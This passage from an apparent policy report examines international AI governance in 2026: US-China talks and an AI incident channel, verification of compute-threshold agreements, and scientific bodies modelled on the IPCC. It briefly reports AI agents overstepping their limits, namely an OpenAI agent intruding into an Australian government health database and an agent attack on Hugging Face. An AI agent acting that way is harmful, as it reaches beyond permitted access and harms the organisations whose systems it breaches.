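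Chinese officials have changed this position little since. At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International. China also asked for more open-source cooperation and for public oversight of technology companies. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against security risks and always keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

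China gives up little at present by supporting a UN institution, since the United States opposes one and nobody has proposed precise duties for it. The UN also suits China because many developing countries vote there, and China has offered them AI partnerships. Xi's concern about safety may still be sincere, since a government can want both foreign support and protection from a dangerous technology. Economic growth also remains central for China. At the APEC meeting, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth".

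China also has export controls. In 2020 it added several AI techniques to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. One was personalised recommendation based on data analysis, which gave the government a say over any foreign sale of the system behind TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

If China applied similar controls to its frontier models, its government could decide which ones other countries could run themselves. That would fit poorly with calling AI a shared asset.

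### What Trump and Xi put in writing

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

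Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China treated those talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, while American officials saw them as a specialised channel for managing national security risks.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the two countries' trade negotiators would reportedly coordinate the talks. These officials already met often, which made the channel more stable, but Fudan expected the talks to lean towards trade and export controls. Bessent, who also handles trade talks, worked with Chinese officials on a channel for AI incidents the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

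Expectations for that visit were low. On 24 September Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). China's position probably differed somewhat, because Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

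Late the next day the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to systems that greatly exceed human ability.

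China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue in a one-page statement and announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the statement "light on details". Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. If one of its own companies' agents broke into a foreign database, either government could decide the incident did not qualify.

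The results of the November meeting are less certain, as the table shows.

| Subject | What governments or state media published | What was only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments announced it | – |
| AI dialogue (September) | Both governments announced it, with an exchange due by November | That this exchange might be the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen |
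| "Minimum guardrails" (19 November) | Xi's general call to coordinate against security risks | That the two leaders agreed to establish them |
| Humans in military decisions (19 November) | Xi's general call for human control of AI | Bessent's account of an agreement |

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an unsigned BigGo Finance report, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not list what the guardrails would contain. Xinhua's account of the meeting, edited by Xiong, mentions no such agreement. Xinhua reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on "super intelligence", farm products and energy.

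Bessent described the military understanding on television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

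The agreement on the incident channel is the firmest result of the year because both governments announced it in writing. But they published separate summaries, and neither has said it is legally bound by the agreement. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle some of the details.

### Governments that want an oversight body

Many European governments, Canada and Australia want more than a channel between two powers. France's foreign minister asked the Security Council for common rules within the UN, stronger safeguards and a global mechanism for governing AI. The British foreign secretary told the same meeting that people could gain the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. Other governments had made a similar request two days earlier in the Call for Control. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global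 governance an "enormous risk" and cited biological, economic and democratic dangers, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

These governments are exposed to models whose developers they mostly cannot supervise. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. According to The News International, Australia learned of the intrusion only months after it happened. An international body that received reports of such incidents could have warned Australia much sooner, whereas an American-Chinese channel might not have helped, since Australia is not part of it.

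Their position also has a weakness, because most of these countries have few frontier developers and are asking others to accept most of the burden. American officials can dismiss the request as an attempt to restrain American companies, especially since the EU has postponed some of its own AI rules. France and the United Kingdom are partial exceptions, because both have important AI laboratories and would bear some of the burden themselves.

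### Access to computing and a voice in decisions

For many developing countries, being left out of AI is a more immediate danger than losing control of it. A country without data centres, trained engineers or models that work in its languages may gain little from it and still suffer from fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Its government has reason to ask for computing power and training before it agrees to rules, as participants did at the Bridgetown summit.

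The day after that summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that most states, including many developing ones, had had little say in the AI technologies that would shape their futures, and warned of a growing "AI divide". He presents the UN's dialogue on AI governance as a place where every country has a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, for example, could lose business under the new American chip rule, which they had no part in making.

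Not all developing countries put safety second. Liberia's ambassador argued that the Security Council should not wait for a collapse before organising common defences. Interest in AI also extends beyond rich countries. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speakers raised it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But access and safety can conflict. Open-weight models give poor countries a cheap way to get advanced AI, and a rule restricting these models would remove that option.

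China has courted these governments more actively than the United States has. In July it formed AI partnerships in Shanghai with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South. European governments that want an oversight body may have to compete with such offers, because poorer countries would have little reason to choose a proposal that offers inspections but no computing.

### Disagreement among experts

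Governments also receive conflicting advice. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). At the same meeting, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned against fear-based narratives and imagery from science fiction. Neither man disputed the July attack by AI agents on Delangue's company, but they drew different lessons from it.

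Bengio wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Delangue thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and wanted wider use of open-source tools to spread control among more people. A government that followed Bengio might restrict the most capable open models, while one that followed Delangue might encourage them.

Surveys have found a similar spread of opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and opinions may have changed. There is no record of past AI catastrophes that could show which estimates are best.

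This uncertainty can block an agreement even between governments with the same values. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. A government that puts the chance at 10% expects the rule to prevent $5 billion in losses, so it accepts. A government that puts the chance at 1% expects it to prevent only $0.5 billion, so it refuses. Each is acting sensibly on its own estimate, and neither can prove the other wrong. Governments can also choose experts whose advice suits their industries.

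The Council's invited speakers agreed more about sharing information. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio, Delangue, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all asked for better international reporting of AI incidents. Even a government that doubts AI could cause human extinction could still want a warning when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. Amodei also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

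### The speed of AI beside treaties

A treaty like the Council of Europe's takes years to prepare, and several generations of frontier models can appear in that time. If negotiators define frontier AI by the computing power used in training, developers may reach the same abilities with less computing power before the treaty takes effect.

The speed of AI progress also makes governments more reluctant to commit, because they do not know which companies or countries will lead in five years, or how burdensome a rule written today would be by then. Expecting very rapid progress also makes the argument from rivalry more persuasive, because a short delay could seem enough to make a country fall behind.

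Governments can make informal arrangements faster than treaties, but these are also easier to end. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, far sooner than they could have concluded a treaty. The Geneva talks had also begun without a treaty, and a change of American president ended them.

A treaty can gain some of this speed and remain durable if its members can update the technical rules without ratifying a new text each time. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, with some further conditions, and the new limits bind even parties that voted against them. Members of an AI treaty could update its capability thresholds in the same way. The United States would probably resist this more than a fixed rule, since other governments could tighten the limits on American companies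 without its consent.

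## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

Governments that would restrain their AI developers only if others did the same need a way to verify that the others have. Verification differs from domestic monitoring, in which a regulator can demand a company's files and fine it for refusing, because governments seldom have such power over what a company does in another country. It is also separate from enforcement, which deals with a breach after someone has found it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites but leaves punishment to governments.

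Companies' reports to domestic regulators are a poor substitute for outside checks, because a rival government would have to trust both the company and the state that supervises it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that European, American and British oversight had all relied on computing figures from the developers themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

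### What makes AI hard to check, and what helps

AI models are harder to track than missiles, which inspectors can count, or reactors, which are hard to move. A model is a set of files, so a developer can copy it to another country and keep the original. The chips that train models also run them for customers and do scientific work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that determining what a data centre does is much harder than locating it.

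It is also harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists this among the main challenges. A developer can show that it tested one model by producing the results, but to show that it trained no other large model, it has to account for nearly everything its chips did.

Training the largest models requires a lot of equipment that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Governments could therefore track new chips from a small number of factories.

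*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) compares checking compliance with an AI agreement to checking compliance with past weapons treaties. It predicts that the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed, provided that governments prepare. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system that they could extend quickly.

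### A sample rule

Suppose several countries agree that developers must report and test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. Suppose also that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the maximum for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The table shows how long training would take.

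| Chips | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A developer would need about 8,000 of these chips, or fewer of a newer kind, to exceed the threshold within a year. The rule would not affect most universities and small companies.

Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, companies would confidentially declare which large groups of chips they own and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

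- The declared work took place as the company described it.
- The work complied with the rule, which here means that the model went through the required tests.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large group of undeclared chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where compliance was hardest to check, so even excellent tests of declared models would achieve little if it could easily hide a data centre.

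### Counting chips and sites

The agreement must define an AI chip. In *Part III* of a study of verification hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider the technical definition in American export controls a useful starting point. They would probably exempt the graphics cards in home computers, because a company that bought enough of them to train a frontier model would be easy to notice.

Countries would then take a census of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how owners would register their chips and inspectors would visit the declared sites to look for a random sample of them. Cameras and guarded exits could show whether chips left between visits.

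A census of AI chips would start with large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Epoch AI had located far fewer chips, since the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

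Smuggling adds to the problem. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If one developer held all of these chips and each matched the H100 in the table, that developer could pass the sample threshold in about a week. In practice, many buyers probably hold them.

Timing signals could also help verify where chips are. A server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But each chip needs a secret key to identify itself, and a country that extracted the key could use another device to reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough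 against a powerful state.

### Confirming a declared run

To prove how it trained a model, a developer would keep the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next and compare the results with the saved copies. This takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. The method is not yet reliable against a developer determined to cheat, who might be able to forge records that pass the comparison. Baker and colleagues list testing for such forgeries as an unsolved research problem.

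Inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time. This is hard because developers often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. Such a gap would not by itself show cheating, since an honest developer could have one too. Even a small gap matters at a large site. If inspectors could not explain 10% of the work of 100,000 chips, the unexplained work would equal that of 10,000 chips, enough to pass the sample threshold in 9.5 months.

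The rule also requires tests, so inspectors must know that the model they tested is the one the company uses. Some AI chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a record of which program and model they ran. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this feature in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit. Scher and Thiergart consider the problem nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but they warn that current hardware may not withstand an attack by a government. Even a verified test can miss a dangerous ability.

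### Looking for undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by the access they need. Some need little or no help from the suspected country, some need its permission, and the rest need rules about the hardware. Finding hidden sites depends mostly on methods that need no permission, such as satellite images and intelligence work.

Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

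This limit of about 10,000 chips comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. It also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide.

How useful satellites are for checking compliance therefore depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training. Four proposed agreements set hard limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the assumed speed, 100 chips could exceed the lowest limit in 9.5 months, and satellites would be unlikely to detect them. Exceeding the highest limit in the same time would take 100,000 chips.

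Any of the people who work on an AI model might report a violation that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project could use a smaller and more loyal team, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find out whether several methods could back each other up. They considered only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they assumed that governments would try hard to hide violations. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check the whole agreement.

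| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Chips may be insecure and need replacing |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar readings, compared with the declared work | The readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
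| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily confirm it |

Governments could start the last three with little preparation, since they already use similar methods elsewhere. The first three need much more research before they can resist a determined government. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the security features of Intel and AMD chips. A hardware flaw that could not be repaired might mean replacing the chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

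In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart made rough estimates of how long individual methods would take to develop. They assumed that governments strongly want an agreement but that some might spend billions of dollars to evade it.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
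| Location checks by timed signals | High | 2 to 4 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Security devices that monitor a chip's work | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The third method works because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange a lot of data, while answering customers' questions needs only small groups of chips. A company could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with slow connections between the groups. Under the sample rule, this would help show that a data centre declared for serving customers was not also training a large model. The arrangement would slow some permitted uses, such as generating video.

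Scher and Thiergart also point out that access can replace technology. Inspectors who are allowed to read a company's code do not need special chips to find out what it is running. Governments could probably verify much of an agreement made next year, but only by letting foreign inspectors see far more than they would like.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees

A hardware-enabled guarantee is a security device that reports or restricts what an AI chip does. In one design, a small processor sits beside the chip in a sealed case, and tampering with the case disables the chip. To help check compliance with the sample rule, the processor could count operations and sign a statement of how much computing a model used.

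The two governments would have to trust the same device, even though each might suspect the other of hiding a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the governments could review an existing design together, develop a new one jointly or use two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip will work. Inspectors would oversee the factories and take some finished devices apart.

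The scheme would not cover the millions of chips already in use until their owners registered them and, where possible, added the device. Aarne and Petrie would therefore keep ordinary inspections and intelligence work as well. They do not expect the sealed case to be perfect at first, so inspectors would also examine randomly chosen devices for damage.

Some versions would also enforce the rules by blocking a forbidden job or shutting down when a licence expired. Whoever controlled the licences could then disable another country's computers. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. A device that only reports would be enough for the sample rule and would probably be easier to agree on.

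Estimates of when the technology could be ready depend on whether it needs new chips. Scher and Thiergart think a device that fits beside existing chips could take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install. Ansari cites 18 months to four years to develop a way of counting operations inside the chip itself, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, so a project that began now might not finish until 2034.

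In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware methods for checking compliance and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. This matters because tracking chips relies on there being few chip factories, and their number may grow.

### Trials in 2026

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes two trials of such methods now under way. Amodo is building a system that records the data passing through a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the calculations to check them. Lucid Computing, a startup, has set up racks of servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team is supposed to publish its failures as well as its successes. Amodo's account gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how well the methods work.

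Researchers are also trying to reduce the number of devices that rivals must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still need other methods to determine from this record whether the work done on the chips complied with an agreement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that inspectors analyse random samples of such records on computers with no outside connection.

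Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work together on how to check compliance. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published on 24 November, examines how the United States and China could turn safety goals into claims that inspectors can check. The researchers found that some methods were more mature than others and that the methods needed more testing, including with officials and companies.

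Verification research has received little money. Baker and colleagues cited $4.1 million in grants for hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. The American government's 2025 budget for AI research was about a thousand times the 2024 grants. Governments may fund more verification research in secret. The lack of tested methods is one obstacle to common rules that a government could reduce without anyone else's consent.

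### False alarms and repeated inspections

Even a fairly accurate test can produce many disputes if inspectors use it widely. Suppose they check 1,000 large data centres every month, and the test wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, producing about ten false alarms a month, or 120 a year. If one data centre is cheating and the test has a 90% chance of catching it, fewer than one alarm in ten will be genuine. An honest site would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

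The real error rates could be higher. Ansari reports that programs have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated. If such a program wrongly flagged 5% of honest sites, it would raise about 50 false alarms a month. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone.

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of honest sites, and its errors are independent of the first test's, there would be only one false alarm every ten months. It would help much less if both tests made the same mistake, such as flagging a weather simulation as AI training. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear results in steps, first asking for an explanation and only later demanding more access or a temporary shutdown.

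Repeated inspections also help to catch real violations. If one inspection has a 20% chance of finding a violation, five have a 67% chance and ten have an 89% chance. This holds only if the inspections are independent. Ten inspections of the declared part of a building will not find chips in a room that inspectors never enter.

Random sampling has a similar limit, because it catches large violations much more easily than small ones. Aarne and Petrie propose examining about one in every 1,000 finished security devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 99% for 5,000 devices but falls to 10% for 100. Sampling is therefore much more useful for checking a rule about large training runs than for guarding against the theft of a model, which might take only one compromised device.

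### Why computing thresholds weaken

A computing threshold is useful because computing is easier to measure than danger, but developers are learning to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and 1,000 chips could train it in 9.5 months. The model would then fall below the sample threshold, and the training site would be too small for satellites to recognise reliably.

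A fixed threshold can also become too strict. Ansari notes that the computing used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold, but the law has no formula that adjusts it automatically.

Developers can also spread training over several sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but the method weakens any rule applied to each building separately. Counting all the chips one developer controls would be more reliable.

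A threshold on the main training run may also miss computing done afterwards. A developer can improve a finished model with more training, let it calculate for longer before it answers, or use a large model to teach a smaller one. One proposed treaty therefore sets a separate limit on later training, and another would require a new licence whenever a change made a model more capable. The sample rule could require new tests after any large improvement, although inspectors would find improvement harder to measure than computing.

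Aarne and Petrie think thresholds can remain useful despite this. More efficient methods also help the developers with the most chips, so those developers should stay ahead. An agreement could keep track of them by changing its threshold regularly. Countries could use what they learned from the leading models to prepare defences before other developers reached the same abilities. This argument is stronger for a duty to report and test than for a permanent ban, because a ban on a particular ability would become harder to check every year.

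A long pause would have the same difficulty. In Gan's model of an agreement to stop frontier development, the supply of computing keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can reach the frontier faster, and the others have less time to respond. Cheaper monitoring allows the agreement to last longer, but the time to respond still shrinks.

Governments could try to limit the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check such limits. New ideas usually need computing to test them, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could at least focus on computing use and on those people. Monitoring people will become less effective as AI does more of the research itself.

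### Inspection without giving away secrets

Companies and governments have good reason to fear inspections. Inspectors need access to the model, data and code to confirm a training run, and these are a developer's most valuable secrets. A rival that copied them would gain years of work. The location of a data centre is less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

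Some methods could show whether a developer had complied without revealing anything else. According to Lawfare, a developer can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another party that the result is genuine without showing the data. For the sample rule, the program might check a training record and report only "above the threshold" or "below the threshold". Purely mathematical proofs of this kind are still too slow for frontier training, according to Ansari.

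A sealed computer centre is a more practical option. Inspectors would supply and guard the computers so they could trust the result. The developer would control the outside of the building and everything that left it, to make sure nobody took the model. Each test would send out only a short answer. The developer would still want to limit the number of tests, because many short answers could together reveal a good deal.

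The two sides would also have to decide how much to publish about the tests. If the methods are public, outside experts can look for flaws and both governments can see that the equipment does not spy on them. But a developer that knows exactly how a test works may find it easier to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some of the methods and keeping others secret.

Military systems are the hardest to check. The Oxford Martin School report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. An agreement could leave these out and still cover the large data centres where developers train frontier models. But if it also exempted military data centres, a government could move its largest training runs there. If the government let inspectors count the chips at such a site but not examine the code, they would learn only that the site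 was large enough to break the rule.

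## Bodies that would assess risks and align national rules

Governments that cannot agree on inspections could still create a body that studies the risks of AI, compares tests or brings national rules closer together. But people who call for an international AI body often mean different kinds of organization. Nabil notes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that Rishi Sunak, as British prime minister, proposed something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A body like CERN would do research without restricting anyone, whereas one like the IAEA would send inspectors.

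*International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them by seven functions.

| Function | What the body does | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Works out what researchers know and where they disagree | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Political consensus | Gives governments a place to agree on principles | G20 |
| Coordination | Brings national rules into line | International Civil Aviation Organization |
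| Enforcement | Prevents dangerous production or use | IAEA inspections |
| Emergency response | Prepares for crises and contains them | World Health Organization's work on outbreaks |
| Joint research | Runs shared projects | CERN |
| Sharing benefits | Gives more countries access to a technology | Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines |

The social innovation scholar Geoff Mulgan and colleagues compared their proposed Global AI Observatory to the IPCC, but it would also keep a database of AI incidents, register important AI systems and help governments draft laws. The IPCC does none of these things for climate change. A government that agreed to "an IPCC for AI" might therefore expect only scientific reports and not realize that its companies' systems would also be registered.

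Scientific assessment, political discussion and coordination all leave the final decision with each government, so they should be the easiest functions to agree on. Most of the international AI bodies that existed in 2026 performed one of them.

### How the climate panel works

The IPCC assesses published studies and does no research of its own. Governments set it up in 1988 through two UN bodies, and it now has 195 member governments. They and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses the authors from these nominees. The authors revise their drafts after comments from other experts and from governments. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 studies and answered over 78,000 comments.

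Governments then approve the summary line by line, and a line passes only if none of them objects. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but governments can still weaken the summary or leave things out. In 2014, for example, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from one summary, though the full report kept the data.

This procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later in treaty talks. The IPCC also avoids recommending particular policies. It can calculate how far emissions must fall to limit warming to 1.5°C, but it does not tell any country how much of the cut to make.

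The IPCC may be hard to copy for AI. Its last full round of reports took about eight years, long enough for developers to release many generations of AI models. *International AI Institutions* also cites the researcher Huw Roberts's point that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. Scientists agree less about some AI risks than they did about the climate in 1988, so an AI panel might mainly publicise their disagreements.

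### Two scientific assessments of AI

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Neither the report nor the panel uses the IPCC's approval procedure.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and safeguards | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI |
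| Who chooses the experts | An elected bureau | The chair chooses the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes them, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Governments approve the summary | Yes | No | No |
| Power to demand company data | No | No | No |
| First report | 1990 | May 2024 (interim) | July 2026 |

Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated the advisers for the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The advisers commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. The UN panel has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General picked from more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

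The UN panel covers a wider subject than the International AI Safety Report, including what AI could do for developing countries. This gives those countries more reason to take part, but leaves less room for frontier risks. The International AI Safety Report can cover those risks in more detail, but fewer governments had a say in who worked on it. Bengio has a leading role in both, so they will probably not contradict each other often. This keeps the message consistent, but it also makes the UN panel less than fully independent as a check on the earlier reports.

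Experts can publish much faster without line-by-line approval. Bengio's team finished its interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit, and published two short updates in late 2025, between full reports. The disadvantage is that governments have not committed themselves to the findings. The United States supported the first full report but declined to back the 2026 edition, according to TIME.

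Both groups also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Outsiders can help measure the climate, but often only the developer knows what an unreleased model can do. *International AI Institutions* recounts that Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who proposed a panel on information technology, hoped it would have enough influence to persuade companies to share important data. If it did not, its reports would mostly describe models that people were already using.

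### Whether agreed science leads to agreed rules

Climate change shows that scientific agreement can help produce a treaty without making it strict. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report that governments had requested.

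Governments agreed to limit ozone-depleting chemicals before the science was complete. Researchers had warned about CFCs since 1974, but when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still confirming that these chemicals had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The original protocol only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. As the evidence became firmer, governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out. The protocol requires a scientific assessment at least every four years, and its members can tighten limits in response. In AI, no treaty sets limits that a scientific panel's findings could change.

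European governments used science even more directly against acid rain. A joint monitoring programme, which *International AI Institutions* lists as a promising model for AI, calculates how much air pollution each country sends to its neighbours. In 1994 negotiators used such figures and a computer model of damage to soils and lakes to set a different cut in sulphur for each country. Nobody can yet calculate how much of the risk from frontier AI comes from each country, so a scientific panel could not determine each country's obligations in the same way.

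A panel could still help when governments disagree mainly about facts. In the earlier example, a rule costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion, so it is worth its cost to any government that puts the chance of catastrophe above 2%. If a panel persuaded the government that had estimated 1% to raise its estimate to 3%, that government would accept the rule. But better estimates might not change its mind if it expected other countries' rules to protect it anyway, or thought the rule would let a rival take the lead.

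### What the UN dialogue produced

When the General Assembly created the scientific panel, it also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups. At the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, 170 countries took part and the panel presented its first assessment. The main published result was a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

Some of the participants wanted the next meeting to go further. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, written with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that scientists and diplomats were working on separate tracks with no structured way to talk. Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, and the two had led the Geneva discussions on safe AI. They asked for:

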